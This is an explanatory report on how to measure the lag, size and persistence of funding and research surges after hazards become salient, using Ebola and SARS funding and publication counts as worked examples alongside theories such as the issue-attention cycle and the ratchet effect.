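# Measuring how fast, how large and how lasting effort surges are after a hazard becomes salient

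## Surges of effort after a hazard becomes salient

In 2013, the year before the West African Ebola outbreak, international donors spent $5.9 billion on health work that benefits many countries at once, such as vaccine research and disease surveillance. Their spending rose to $7.3 billion in 2015, then slipped to $7.0 billion by 2017. Brookings' *Preparing for pandemics such as coronavirus* (2020) attributes the rise chiefly to increased funding for epidemic preparedness and response.

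An outbreak like this is a *salience event*, an event with a specific date after which a hazard receives much more public or official attention. Terrorist attacks, industrial accidents and alarming scientific discoveries can have the same effect. *Effort* is the work or money people put into reducing a hazard, which researchers observe through papers, budgets, staff or donations. A *surge* is a rise in effort after a salience event, above the *baseline*, which is the level expected without the event. The baseline often rises over time, since spending on many hazards grows from year to year even without a salience event.

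Surges differ in how long they take to arrive (lag), how far effort rises above the baseline (size) and how much of the rise remains years later (persistence). A foundation deciding, a month after an outbreak, whether to pay for a disease surveillance network needs to know all three. If governments will fund the same network next year, the grant does little more than start it earlier, but if government money will take five years to arrive, the grant may provide five years of surveillance that nobody else would have funded. If the government money comes quickly but is too small, or ends after three years, the foundation cannot count on it to keep the network running.

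How long funding lasts also affects what it should buy. The International Working Group on Financing Preparedness' *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017) recommends that aid donors concentrate on one-off costs, such as laboratories and specialised training, and that recipient countries take over the running costs wherever possible. When a donor leaves, the laboratory remains, but someone still has to pay its technicians. Unstable funding does harm even before it ends. Think Global Health, an online health policy publication, cites work by Melisa Martínez Álvarez and Arnab Acharya on how unpredictable aid complicates budgeting and makes finance ministries wary of long-term health commitments.

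### The expectation that effort fades

The best-known account of fading attention is the five-stage "issue-attention cycle" that Anthony Downs described in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first, some experts worry about a bad condition but the public does not. Then a dramatic series of events alarms the public, which is also very confident that society can solve the problem soon. In the third stage, people discover what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem, as drivers benefit from the cars that cause smog. Interest then declines as people get discouraged, push the subject out of mind or get bored, usually while a newer issue is catching their attention. Finally, the problem receives less attention for a long period, with occasional revivals of interest.

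Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle. These problems generally hurt a minority much more than the majority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not, or are no longer, intrinsically exciting. An outbreak in a few poor countries fits this description fairly well from the viewpoint of rich donors, but a pandemic that infects most of the world does not.

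Downs also expected some of the added effort to last. He wrote that the institutions and programmes founded while interest is high "almost always persist", and that problems that have been through the cycle almost always receive more attention and public effort on average than problems the public has yet to discover. For a yearly series, his account implies a sudden jump, a gradual decline and a final level somewhat above the old one. He gave no figures for these changes, and he allowed the length of the stages to vary from issue to issue.

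Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, noticed that Downs leaves it unclear whether people grasp the costs before or after the government acts. If the government acts first, public interest has already produced agencies and programmes, which remain when that interest fades. Peters and Hogwood counted 2,071 changes in the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, including the founding, replacement and abolition of agencies. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas that they singled out (defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport), activity averaged 66 percent more after the peak decade than before it.

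That figure needs some caution. In their table, education peaks in the 1970s, the last decade of data, so there is no later decade to compare it with. Housing, which is not among the five, peaked in the 1940s. It had 16 changes in the 1930s and averaged about the same number per decade after the peak. The count also includes reorganisations and closures, so a high number shows that the government was busy with a subject, but not necessarily that it was working harder on it.

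The International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, which brought together experts after the Ebola outbreak, described the usual approach to pandemics as "panic and neglect". Governments and donors spend heavily during a serious outbreak, then fail to fund preparedness once public attention fades. A World Bank blog post from the same period quotes the Bank's president, Jim Kim, on the cycle of "panic, neglect, panic, neglect". A graph of yearly spending would show a spike at each outbreak and a return to near the old level in between. Peter Sands, who chaired the working group, suggested that preparedness loses out in quiet years because success means that nothing happens, and there is always something else to pay for.

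Whether the rise in donor funding after Ebola lasted depends on how it is measured. Work that benefits many countries took 23 percent of donor health funding in 2013, 29 percent in 2015 and 24 percent in 2017, so nearly all of the rise in share was gone within two years. In inflation-adjusted dollars, $1.1 billion of the $1.4 billion rise remained in 2017, because donors' total health spending had grown. Brookings researchers took the decline as evidence of neglect, and they report that donors did not sustain pandemic funding in particular. This is plausible, since the category also covers work unrelated to pandemics, and growth there could hide a steeper fall in preparedness funding. But three observations, each two years apart, cannot show when spending peaked or where it settled.

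### The expectation that effort stays

Economists who study the long-run growth of government have described nearly the opposite pattern. Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom*, report that British government spending rose from 9 to 37 percent of gross national product between 1890 and 1955. Spending peaked in 1900, 1918, 1943 and 1952, all years of war or preparation for war, and between the peaks it settled on plateaus that rose over time.

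Peacock and Wiseman called this upward shift the *displacement effect*. In settled times, people's views of how much tax is tolerable limit public spending, even when they would like more public services. During a war they accept taxes they would earlier have refused, and they go on accepting them after it ends. Peacock and Wiseman also described an "inspection effect", in which a crisis reveals problems people had largely overlooked. They traced the National Health Service partly to wartime bombing, which made it necessary to replace the voluntary hospital services.

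Wars leave behind pensions and debts, which might fully explain why spending is higher afterwards. Peacock and Wiseman tested this by excluding war-related spending, and then peacetime defence as well, but the peaks and plateaus remained. However, they said explicitly that social disturbances do not inevitably raise spending permanently. The Great Depression produced no displacement in Britain, though it seemed to produce a marked one in the United States.

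The economist Robert Higgs made a similar argument about American government in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*, and his term for it, the *ratchet effect*, is now the usual one. In *Government Growth*, a later encyclopedia entry, Higgs accepts that governments reversed much of their wartime expansion after the world wars. But each episode still left government permanently larger, partly because emergency powers remain in statutes and court rulings. Higgs gave at least as much weight to a change in beliefs, in which people who have lived through a period of active government come to regard it as normal.

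His model's test for a lasting effect is demanding. After the crisis, government must shrink but remain larger than it would have been had it kept growing at its earlier rate. It must then stay above that path indefinitely, or at least until another crisis. If it ever returned to that path, the crisis would count as a passing disturbance, however long it had lasted.

Eleven weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Hanke and Higgs (2001) applied the ratchet idea to the new emergency in *Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet*, arguing that the laws, agencies and budgets created in a crisis often become permanent. Others have since extended the idea to successive crises. Hall and Yonk (2025), in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, describe work on the American nuclear weapons programme, which grew first in response to Nazi Germany and then to a nuclear-armed Soviet Union. Successive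 crises make persistence hard to measure, because effort that seems to have lasted may be a response to the next event. The nuclear case also includes a reversal, the reduction of arsenals from the mid-1960s, which the researchers use ideology to explain.

A higher level long after a crisis does not show that the crisis raised it, which is a weakness of the ratchet account and matters for every series of this kind. An exchange on Econlib (2014) discussed the economist Tyler Cowen's counterexample of Sweden, which acquired a large government while staying out of both world wars. One reader replied that Sweden had felt those crises without fighting in them, and that its spending fell partway back after the Second World War. The figures in Higgs's encyclopedia entry are consistent with both views. British government spending rose from 12.7 percent of national output in 1913 to 26.2 percent in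 1920, while Swedish spending barely moved, from 10.4 to 10.9 percent. Yet by 1980 spending had reached 60.1 percent in Sweden and 43.0 percent in Britain. The effect of the First World War is clear in the British figures, but the war can hardly have been necessary for a large government sixty years later. Higgs grants that government would have grown without crises, so his claim depends on how fast one thinks it would have grown.

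An invented example shows how these expectations differ. Suppose a programme spends $100 million a year and its budget grows by 3 percent annually. With no salience event, it would spend about $134 million after ten years. Suppose instead that an attack lifts its budget to $300 million in the second year. On the panic-and-neglect account, spending in year ten should be back at around $134 million or lower. On Higgs's account, it should be clearly above that and remain so. Peacock and Wiseman would look for a lasting rise in the programme's share of national output.

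Downs is harder to classify because he compared a problem's later treatment with its treatment before discovery, without allowing for growth that would have happened anyway. A budget of $130 million in year ten would fit his claim but count against Higgs's, while $200 million would fit both. They disagree less than their slogans suggest, and part of their disagreement comes from the choice of baseline.

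### Four ways to observe effort

Publications are the easiest kind of effort to count over long periods. The number of papers on a hazard each year measures how much research people finished, so it lags behind their decisions to start the work.

Budgets show what governments decided to spend. Peters and Hogwood warned that they can grow without anyone deciding that a hazard deserves more, for instance when more people become entitled to a benefit. Budgets can also lag far behind a change in policy. By Higgs's account, the US Social Security Act of 1935 took two decades to have a major effect on federal spending.

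Staff numbers measure how many people an agency has working on a hazard, but they don't reflect people changing what they do without changing employer. Peters and Hogwood mention the US Army Corps of Engineers, which greatly changed its approach to the environment without significantly changing its structure.

Donations from foundations and individuals need no vote in a legislature, so they can in principle move faster than public money, in either direction.

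All four measures depend heavily on what is counted. Donors spent $7.0 billion in 2017 on work benefiting many countries, more than the $6.5 billion that Think Global Health reports for pandemic preparedness from 1990 to 2021. The figures do not conflict, because the first includes research on neglected diseases and the general leadership of global health, while the second covers only aid for preparedness. An analyst who switched definitions partway through a series would find a false surge or collapse. Adding the four measures together would also count some effort more than once, because a single grant may appear as a donation, pay a scientist's salary and lead to a paper.

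Budgets, staff and donations are inputs, while papers, vaccines, inspections and working laboratories are outputs. Neither is the same as reduced risk, which means that the harm has become less likely or would be less severe. A surge in effort does not show that the hazard became smaller. Nor does it show that the hazard had been growing, because Downs thought that conditions are usually far worse before the public takes an interest than by the time it does.

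Think Global Health describes research across countries in which traditional measures of preparedness, such as health-care capacity, had no meaningful connection with how countries fared during COVID-19. Trust in government was more closely associated with infections and vaccine uptake. The research compared countries' capacities, not years of higher and lower spending, so it does not prove that preparedness money was wasted. It is still a reason not to assume that a larger budget means less danger.

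Malaria offers evidence that effort can fall once a hazard seems to be under control. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the disease came back 75 times across 61 countries after such periods, and according to Brookings most of these resurgences happened because policymakers had withdrawn funding.

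## Computing lag, size and persistence from a yearly series

A lag, a size and a rate of decline can be computed from a yearly series with simple arithmetic, but the analyst must first date the event and estimate what would have happened without it, which is harder. Research funding for Ebola is a good worked example because the surge was large and the series is short. According to *Keep focus on emerging infections, Disease X* (2020), an article from the news site SciDev.Net, funders spent $178 million on Ebola research in 2014, $594 million in 2015 and about $360 million in 2018. The figures come from G-FINDER, a yearly survey of research funding by the think tank Policy Cures Research.

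### Dating the event

Each lag starts at the event date, t₀. This date is obvious for a terrorist attack, but an outbreak has several possible dates. The West African Ebola outbreak began around the end of 2013, the first reports reached the World Health Organization (WHO) in March 2014, and WHO declared an international emergency that August.

The start of the outbreak is a poor date to measure lag from, because nobody can respond to an outbreak before it is noticed. The first official report works for measuring how quickly institutions could have acted. The emergency declaration is closer to when attention became widespread, so it is better for measuring how quickly funding rises after that.

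The choice of start date can change a comparison between outbreaks. Lurie and Kelland (2026), in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, count 138 days between the first reports and the declaration in West Africa, but only 12 in the 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rarer species of Ebola, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Suppose a funder had paid its first grant 60 days after each declaration. Its lag from the declaration would be 60 days in both outbreaks, but its lag from the first reports would be 198 days in West Africa and 72 in the DRC. It is best to pick the start date before looking at the funding, because it is otherwise easy to choose whichever date gives the expected lag.

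### Choosing the baseline

Analysts cannot observe the baseline in year t, B(t), once the event has happened, so they have to estimate it from earlier years. G-FINDER has no Ebola data from earlier years. Paul Barnsley, its lead author on emerging diseases, said on the podcast Contain This (*Who is funding R&D for emerging infectious diseases?*) that his team began collecting these data in 2014 because of the outbreak. This problem is common because people often start counting work on a hazard only once it has become salient.

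Fitchett, Lichtman and colleagues filled the gap by reviewing the grant records of public and philanthropic funders in Britain, the European Union and the United States. For Ebola and the related Marburg virus, they found $59.6 million in funding in 2013 and an average of $35.3 million a year from 1997 to 2013. These figures allow three kinds of baseline.

The simplest baseline is the last quiet year, here 2013. It includes any growth before the event and needs no assumption about the future. But a single large grant can distort one year, and funding in this series can change sharply between years. It rose from $16.5 million in 2006 to $45.7 million in 2007, for instance.

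An average over several years smooths out such jumps. In a growing field, however, the average is lower than the level just before the surge, so it makes the surge look larger. Fitchett and colleagues put funding in 2014 at $164.0 million, which is 2.8 times the 2013 figure but 4.6 times the long-run average. The 9.5-fold increase they report compares that average with an annual rate of $337.1 million for 2014 and the first months of 2015.

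The third option is to extend the earlier trend. This is the right comparison if the field would have kept growing anyway, and Higgs's test for a ratchet requires it. However, the answer can depend heavily on where the trend starts. Funding grew by about 25 percent a year from 2002, when it was $5.2 million, to 2013, and at that rate it would have reached $181 million by 2018. From 2007 to 2013 it grew by only 4.5 percent a year, which would have led to $74 million by 2018. For a short or erratic series, the last quiet year is usually the safer main baseline, with the average and the trend as checks. A trend is more reliable when growth was steady for ten years or so.

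### Reading off the measures

Subtracting the baseline from observed effort, E(t), gives excess effort:

X(t) = E(t) − B(t)

The remaining measures all come from this series and the event date.

**Onset lag** is t₁ − t₀, where t₁ is the first date at which effort clearly rises above the baseline. A reasonable test for "clearly" is that excess effort is more than twice the standard deviation of the quiet years around their own baseline, and still is at the next observation.

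The rule can give different results for dollar changes and for ratios. Ebola and Marburg funding rose by $104 million in 2014, far more than in any earlier jump that Fitchett and colleagues single out. But as a ratio, the rise was no larger than the one in 2007 and smaller than that in 2003, when funding rose from $5.2 million to $19.4 million. An analyst working in ratios might therefore not have recognised a surge until 2015.

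**Peak lag** = T − t₀, where T is the date at which excess effort is greatest.

**Peak ratio** = E(T) / B(T). The ratio allows comparison between small and large fields, but it exaggerates surges in fields that were tiny beforehand, so the excess in dollars is worth reporting too.

**Cumulative excess** is the sum of X(t) over the years from the event to the end of the series. It measures the total extra work or money, which can be small even when the peak is high, if the peak is brief.

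**Retention** after n years = X(T + n) / X(T).

**Half-life** = n × ln 2 / ln[X(T) / X(T + n)]. This formula assumes that excess effort falls by the same fraction every year and eventually disappears. It needs only two observations, one at the peak and one n years later.

With 2014 as the baseline, the peak ratio for the Ebola figures was 594 / 178, or 3.3. Excess effort was $416 million in 2015 and $182 million in 2018, so three-year retention was 182 / 416, or 44 percent. The half-life was 3 × ln 2 / ln(416 / 182), or about 2.5 years. With a baseline of zero, retention would be 61 percent and the half-life about 4.2 years.

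However, 2014 was already an outbreak year. Policy Cures first put Ebola funding at $165 million for 2014 and a little over $10 million a year before that, according to Medical Xpress' *New funding for Ebola hides an ongoing decline* (2015). The development policy blog Devpolicy calculated that 2014 funding was about 16 times the previous amount. A peak ratio of 3.3 therefore compares the second year of the response with the first and leaves out most of the initial jump.

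The table applies each baseline to the same two observations, $594 million in 2015 and $360 million in 2018.

| Baseline | Level in 2015 | Peak ratio | Three-year retention | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 spending | $178m | 3.3 | 44% | 2.5 years |
| 2013 spending | $60m | 10 | 56% | 3.6 years |
| 1997–2013 average | $35m | 17 | 58% | 3.8 years |
| Policy Cures' earlier level | about $10m | about 59 | 60% | 4.1 years |
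| Trend from 2007 | $65m | 9.1 | 54% | 3.4 years |
| Trend from 2002 | $93m | 6.4 | 36% | 2.0 years |
| Zero | $0 | undefined | 61% | 4.2 years |

The rows that use grant records mix two sources. Fitchett and colleagues included Marburg but left out companies, whereas G-FINDER includes companies, so these rows are a sensitivity test and not precise estimates. They show that the peak ratio varies much more than the other measures, from 3.3 to about 59, while the half-life only roughly doubles between its lowest and highest values.

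Cumulative excess is also sensitive to the baseline. Ebola research received about $2.5 billion from 2014 to 2020. Only about half of this had arrived by the end of the West African outbreak in 2016, according to the World Economic Forum's *How the lessons from Ebola helped the COVID-19 response* (2022). The excess over the seven years is about $2.4 billion against a baseline of $10 million a year, but only about $1.25 billion against $178 million a year. The data source can matter even more than the baseline. For all Ebola aid, including the emergency response, *A systematic examination of international funding flows* found totals for 2014 to 2019 ranging from $2.5 billion to $13.1 billion.

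### A model of the decline

A half-life from two observations assumes that nothing lasts. To allow for a lasting part, one can describe effort after the peak with this formula:

E(t) = B(t) + A[p + (1 − p)2^(−(t − T)/h)], for t ≥ T

Here t is the date in years, E(t) is observed effort, B(t) is the baseline and T is the date of the peak. A is excess effort at the peak, which was $416 million for Ebola against the 2014 baseline. The plateau share, p, is the fraction of A, between 0 and 1, that does not fade within the period observed. h is the time the rest takes to fall by half.

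At the peak, the expression in square brackets equals 1, so effort is B + A. The fading part falls to half its original size after one half-life and to a quarter after two. Effort settles at B + Ap. The panic-and-neglect account predicts a p near zero, while the ratchet account predicts a p clearly above zero even when B(t) follows the earlier trend.

Two Ebola observations are not enough to determine both p and h. The 2018 figure is consistent with a p of 0 and a half-life of 2.5 years, a p of 0.2 and a half-life of 1.7 years, or a p of 0.4 and a half-life of nine months. Spending would settle at $178 million, $261 million and $344 million a year respectively. A foundation deciding whether to support the field therefore could not tell from these observations whether the surge will disappear or nearly double funding permanently.

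### Other curves for fading attention

Researchers who study how attention fades have tried several other curves. The *single exponential* is the model above with p set to 0. A *power law* falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly, with no fixed half-life. One version that starts at the peak value is X(t) = A(1 + t − T)^(−k), where t − T is the number of years since the peak and a larger k means a faster decline.

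Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, followed the daily views of nearly 5 million YouTube videos for eight months. About a tenth of the videos had bursts of views that declined as a power law, with exponents clustered around 1.4, 0.6 and 0.2. In their model, views decline fastest (an exponent near 1.4) after an outside push, such as being featured on the site, if viewers do not pass the video on. If viewers do pass it on, the exponent is near 0.6. The slowest decline (near 0.2) follows bursts that built up through word of mouth. With an exponent of 0.6, daily views would fall to half their day-10 level by about day 32 and to a quarter by about day 100.

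Salience events resemble the outside push, which Crane and Sornette illustrate with the sudden jump in searches for "tsunami" after the Asian disaster of December 2004. Their result suggests looking at the years before a peak as well as after it, since effort that was already building may fade more slowly. *Novelty and Collective Attention* (2007), which used data on a million users of an online news site, also found a decline slower than exponential.

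For yearly data, Candia and others (2019) proposed a sum of two exponentials, C₁e^(−αt) + C₂e^(−βt), in which one part fades quickly and the other slowly. They tested it on citations of papers and patents and on online attention to songs, films and biographies. *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity* (2020) links the two parts to communicative memory, which people keep up by talking, and cultural memory, which survives in texts and other records. The plateau model is the special case in which the slow part does not fade, with C₁ = A(1 − p), α = ln 2 / h, C₂ = Ap and β = 0. A positive plateau share need not mean that effort will last forever, because the slow part may be fading too slowly to detect within the period observed.

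These studies measured attention, which people can withdraw easily, whereas a research programme is harder to stop because it has contracts and employees. Attention and funding also decline at very different speeds. Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022) found in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* that views of Wikipedia articles about earthquakes, terrorist attacks and other events switched from fast to slow decline 10 to 11 days after the peak. Research on attention can suggest shapes for a funding curve, but not its half-life.

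A few yearly observations also cannot show which curve shape is right. The table gives excess effort as a percentage of its peak for three curves that all pass through the Ebola retention figure of 44 percent after three years.

| Years after peak | Single exponential | Plateau share of 20% | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 76 | 73 | 66 |
| 2 | 58 | 56 | 52 |
| 3 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
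| 4 | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| 10 | 6 | 21 | 24 |

Over the first five points, the curves never differ by more than 10 percentage points, or about $40 million for Ebola. Ordinary revisions to funding figures can be that large. GHTC's *R&D for Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a fact sheet from January 2020, puts 2017 funding for Zika research at $156 million, but the G-FINDER report published that September puts it at $243 million. A sum of two exponentials also has four free constants, so five observations leave only one to test whether the curve is right.

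Even far more data may not settle which curve fits best. Igarashi and colleagues fitted four curves to 300 daily observations for each event. For mass murders, the typical share of variation explained was between 79.8 and 80.1 percent for all four curves. In the table, the single exponential is clearly different from the other two by year ten, but the plateau and the power law are still only 3 points apart. With five yearly points, it is better to report retention after a stated number of years and to treat the half-life as a summary of the decline so far.

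### Common errors

Yearly data hide lags of months. Ebola funding peaked in 2015, one calendar year after the emergency declaration of August 2014, but the peak could have come anywhere from 5 to 17 months after the declaration. For the 2026 Ebola outbreak, a yearly series would show a lag of zero for responses that came months apart. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, issued its first vaccine contracts within two weeks, according to Lurie and Kelland. On September 16, CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) announced $3.9 million for research on the outbreak's spread. Global Health EDCTP3's *Four new projects launched to respond to Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026) followed on November 26, about six months after the emergency declaration.

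It also matters whether a series records money when it is committed or when it is paid. G-FINDER counts money that funders have paid out, while the Pandemic PACT database, described in *Living mapping review of global research funding for high-risk pathogens* (Furst, Antonio and colleagues, 2026), counts commitments. If a funder commits $50 million over five years, a series that dates the whole award to its start will show $50 million in the first year and nothing afterwards. A series of payments may show $10 million in each of the five years, which makes the same grant look smaller at its peak but longer-lasting.

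A change in G-FINDER's scope slightly exaggerated the rise in 2015. According to WHO's *R&D funding flows for neglected diseases (G-FINDER)*, the survey's category for Ebola and similar diseases covered only Ebola in 2014 and added other haemorrhagic fevers in 2015. Chapman, Abela-Oversteegen and colleagues (2016), in *Neglected Disease Research and Development*, reported $164 million for the category in 2014 and $631 million in 2015, a ratio of 3.8. For Ebola alone, the 2015 figure was $574 million and the ratio was 3.5. To check whether changes in who answered the survey affected the result, they also compared only funders that reported in both years. Ebola spending by this group rose by 258 percent, to 3.6 times its 2014 level.

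Some series end before the surge peaks. In December 2015, the newest G-FINDER figure was for 2014, and an analyst could easily have mistaken that year for the peak. The 2015 figure, more than three times as high, came out only in February 2017. When the highest value is also the last one, the measured peak ratio and peak lag are lower bounds, and retention and half-life can't be calculated yet.

A second event can restart a surge, as happened with Ebola funding in the worked example. Policy Cures Research's *Amidst COVID-19, Disease X looms and more cross-cutting R&D funds needed* (2020) reports that funding fell as the West African epidemic waned, until a new outbreak in the DRC ended the decline in 2018. Barnsley describes a lull in 2017 and a rebound the following year. The half-life of 2.5 years therefore runs from the peak of one surge into the early part of another.

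Ending the calculation in 2017 gives a much faster decline. GHTC puts funding that year at $274 million for Ebola and Marburg together, which implies two-year retention of 23 percent against the 2014 baseline and a half-life of slightly under a year. The $274 million estimate may be too low, because the Zika estimate in the same fact sheet differs greatly from the later one. But since funding rebounded in 2018, the 2017 level must have been below $360 million, which still means a half-life of less than 1.7 years. If the data allow, one can fit a separate surge to each event and add them together, although this doubles the number of constants to estimate.

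Funding fell again in 2019, while deaths in the DRC were still rising. Barnsley attributes the drop mainly to researchers having largely finished developing two vaccines, two treatments and a rapid test. A short half-life can therefore mean that the work is done, and the funding series alone can't distinguish this from neglect.

Repeated outbreaks also complicate the choice of baseline. Del Olmo Suárez-Llanos, García-Vaz and Diago-Navarro (2026) compare Ebola outbreaks in 2012, 2014–2016, 2018–2020 and 2026. The baseline for 2026 should include whatever funding remained from the earlier surges, because measuring against 2013 would attribute that funding to the new outbreak.

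## Counting publications

New outbreaks kept restarting Ebola funding, which made its decline hard to measure. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a simpler case because there have been no known infections since 2004. This coronavirus disease appeared in southern China in November 2002 and killed 774 people. One measure of the research response is the number of SARS papers published each year. Databases of papers go back decades, so they provide a baseline from before the outbreak, which the G-FINDER survey lacked for Ebola.

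Researchers call this kind of counting *bibliometrics*. The results depend on how the analyst searches the database, and for SARS the choice of search changes even the year of the peak.

### From a search to a yearly series

The analyst first chooses a database. PubMed is free and covers medical research. Web of Science covers all fields but is selective about journals. *Global research trends of World Health Organization's top eight emerging pathogens* (Sweileh, 2017) used Scopus because it covers about 20 percent more than Web of Science and includes many journals from the developing countries where outbreaks occurred.

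The choice of database greatly affects the count in the first months of a surge. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *How scientific research reacts to international public health emergencies*, searched for COVID-19 papers on April 9, 2020, ten weeks after WHO declared an international emergency. They found 231 in Web of Science, 2,170 in PubMed and 668 in CNKI, the largest database of Chinese journals.

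The next step is to write the search terms. A narrow search misses papers that use another name for the hazard, while a broad one includes unrelated papers. A search for "SARS", for instance, can also find chemistry papers that use "SARs" for structure–activity relationships. Zhang and colleagues counted the bare abbreviation only if "virus" or "coronavirus" also appeared, which should remove most errors of this kind. Fields whose vocabulary is still changing, such as AI safety, are harder to search for than a disease with one official name.

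The count also depends on which parts of each paper the search covers. Klingelhöfer, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Coronavirus*, searched only titles for disease names, because including abstracts and keywords returned many irrelevant papers. But a title search misses papers that discuss a disease without naming it in the title.

The analyst must then decide which types of document to count. In Sweileh's sample of 8,619 publications on eight dangerous diseases, 77 percent were ordinary articles and 11 percent reviews. The rest were mostly letters, notes, conference papers and editorials. Journals can print a letter much sooner than a laboratory can finish an experiment, so including letters tends to move the peak earlier. Counting only articles and reviews measures research effort better, but counting everything shows attention earlier.

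After that, it helps to divide by the total number of papers in the field. Kagan, Moran-Gilad and Fire (2020), in *Scientometric trends for coronaviruses and other emerging viral infections*, call the result the *normalised paper rate*. For disease d in year y, it is:

NPR = (papers on disease d in year y) / (all papers in medicine or biology in year y)

A study of more than 35 million papers compared nine diseases: SARS, Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS, another coronavirus disease), Ebola, swine flu, avian influenza, influenza in general, HIV/AIDS, and hepatitis B and C. It matched the diseases' names and aliases against titles and dropped papers with fewer than five references, to exclude things like news columns. By this measure, the SARS peak was twice as high as the Ebola peak and more than 16 times as high as the MERS peak.

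The number of papers on a topic needs to be divided by the total number of papers because scientists publish more every year. Morgan and David (2015), in *Do citation trends reflect epidemiologic patterns?*, report that PubMed had 619,182 entries for 2004 and 1,088,434 for 2014. A disease with the same number of papers in both years would have lost 43 percent of its share. The yearly number of HIV/AIDS papers was stable from 1999 to 2014, but their share of PubMed declined from a peak of 28 per thousand in 1998, so an analyst could report a plateau using the counts or a decline using the shares.

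The raw count is better for estimating how much work scientists published on a hazard, and the share is better for estimating how much priority they gave it. Shares are usually safer for comparing surges decades apart, partly because papers have become shorter, so more papers need not mean more work. But a share can fall simply because scientists have taken up other subjects. A very large surge also looks smaller as a share because its papers add to the total.

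Finally, the analyst checks the search by hand. *Precision* is the fraction of retrieved papers that are about the hazard, and reading a random sample is enough to estimate it. Sweileh reviewed 10 percent of his articles, while Zhang and colleagues checked all of their COVID-19 papers. *Recall* is the fraction of all relevant papers that the search finds, which is harder to estimate because it requires a separate list of relevant papers. Kagan and colleagues used the subject headings in PubMed as their list, and their title search found 73 percent of the papers with the right heading.

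A recall of 73 percent makes the counts too low, but it does not affect the peak ratio unless recall changes from year to year. If a search finds 60 percent of relevant papers in quiet years and 80 percent at the peak, because researchers have started naming a newly famous disease in their titles, the peak ratio will be a third too high. This is a form of *relabelling*, in which existing work is counted under a new heading, so measured effort rises more than real effort. Measuring recall in one sample from before the event and another from after it would reveal the change.

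### Research peaks after outbreaks

Zhang and colleagues found 32,167 articles and reviews in Web of Science on SARS, Ebola, Zika and H1N1, the influenza strain behind the 2009 pandemic. Papers on SARS peaked at 716 in 2004 and those on H1N1 at about 2,200 in 2011. Ebola papers peaked in 2016 and Zika papers in 2018. Counted in calendar years, papers on H1N1, Ebola and Zika peaked two years after WHO declared each an emergency, and SARS papers peaked one year after WHO recognized the disease in February 2003. Funding for Ebola research peaked in 2015, a year before the papers.

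Research can take longer to peak when a disease spreads gradually. West Nile virus caused an outbreak in New York City in 1999, but its share of PubMed papers didn't peak until 2004, according to Morgan and David. Their counts of papers on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that was moving into new regions, rose from 8 in 2005 to 170 in 2010 and 306 in 2014, and the data end before any peak.

No papers on SARS appeared before 2003, so its peak ratio is undefined. Klingelhöfer and colleagues avoid this problem by counting articles on all coronaviruses. These numbered fewer than 100 a year before 2003, rose to 290 in 2003 and 679 in 2004, then fell sharply in 2005. Their share of articles in the science index of Web of Science rose from an earlier average of 0.77 per 10,000 to 8.41 per 10,000 in 2004, a peak ratio of about 11.

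Their figures also show how much dividing by the total lowers measured persistence. In 2016, there were 340 coronavirus articles, half as many as in 2004, but their share was 2.46 per 10,000. With the baseline subtracted, twelve-year retention is between 42 and 50 percent by count and 22 percent by share. Even the lower figure overstates what remained of the SARS surge, because coronavirus research began rising again in 2012, the year MERS appeared.

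The Ebola outbreak that began in the DRC in August 2018 may have been an emergency without a surge. Zhang and colleagues found no visible increase in Ebola papers, which had been falling since 2016 and then fell slightly faster. But their series ends in 2019, and WHO declared the emergency only in July of that year. Papers had peaked two years after each of the three earlier declarations, so the data end too early to rule out a response.

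Still, papers appeared much faster after the West African outbreak. Morgan and David found 108 Ebola papers in PubMed for 2013 and 892 for 2014, the year of that declaration. By the end of 2019, the DRC outbreak had lasted nearly a year and a half without any such jump. This suggests a weaker early response, although any research funded in the 2018 rebound might well have come out after the series ended.

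### Why counts of the same outbreak disagree

Four counts of SARS papers give two different peak years. Two of those counts also give a peak year for Ebola, and they differ by two years.

| Count | Database | Documents included | SARS peak | Ebola peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan and David | PubMed | All types | 2003 (over 1,200) | Data end in 2014 |
| Sweileh | Scopus | All journal items except corrections | 2003 | 2014 |
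| Zhang and colleagues | Web of Science | Articles and reviews | 2004 (716) | 2016 |
| Klingelhöfer and colleagues | Web of Science | Original articles | 2004 (679, all coronaviruses) | Not counted |

Both counts that put the SARS peak in 2003 include letters and editorials, and both that put it in 2004 exclude them. This fits with commentary appearing before finished research. But the counts also draw on different databases, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in peak year is due to document type.

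Search terms probably explain part of the difference in size. Morgan and David accepted "SARS" alone as a match and found 12,227 papers up to the end of 2014. Zhang and colleagues found 5,685, even though their series runs five years longer. Some of the additional papers may concern structure–activity relationships (SARs). Such papers would appear every year, so they would raise the baseline but would not by themselves create a peak in 2003.

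The disagreement over Ebola is harder to explain. Sweileh's data end in 2015, so they could not have shown a peak in 2016. But if the number of papers had still been rising, the count would have been highest in 2015, not 2014. Letters and editorials may again have made the peak earlier, or Scopus may not yet have added all the papers from 2015. The peak lag for Ebola research is less than one calendar year by one method and two years by another, so an analyst comparing hazards should use the same database and document types for all of them.

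COVID-19 research grew faster than SARS research had. By April 9, 2020, PubMed had 2,170 papers on COVID-19, well above Morgan and David's total for SARS in all of 2003. But this count covers only ten weeks of the emergency, which is too short to calculate a peak ratio or a half-life.

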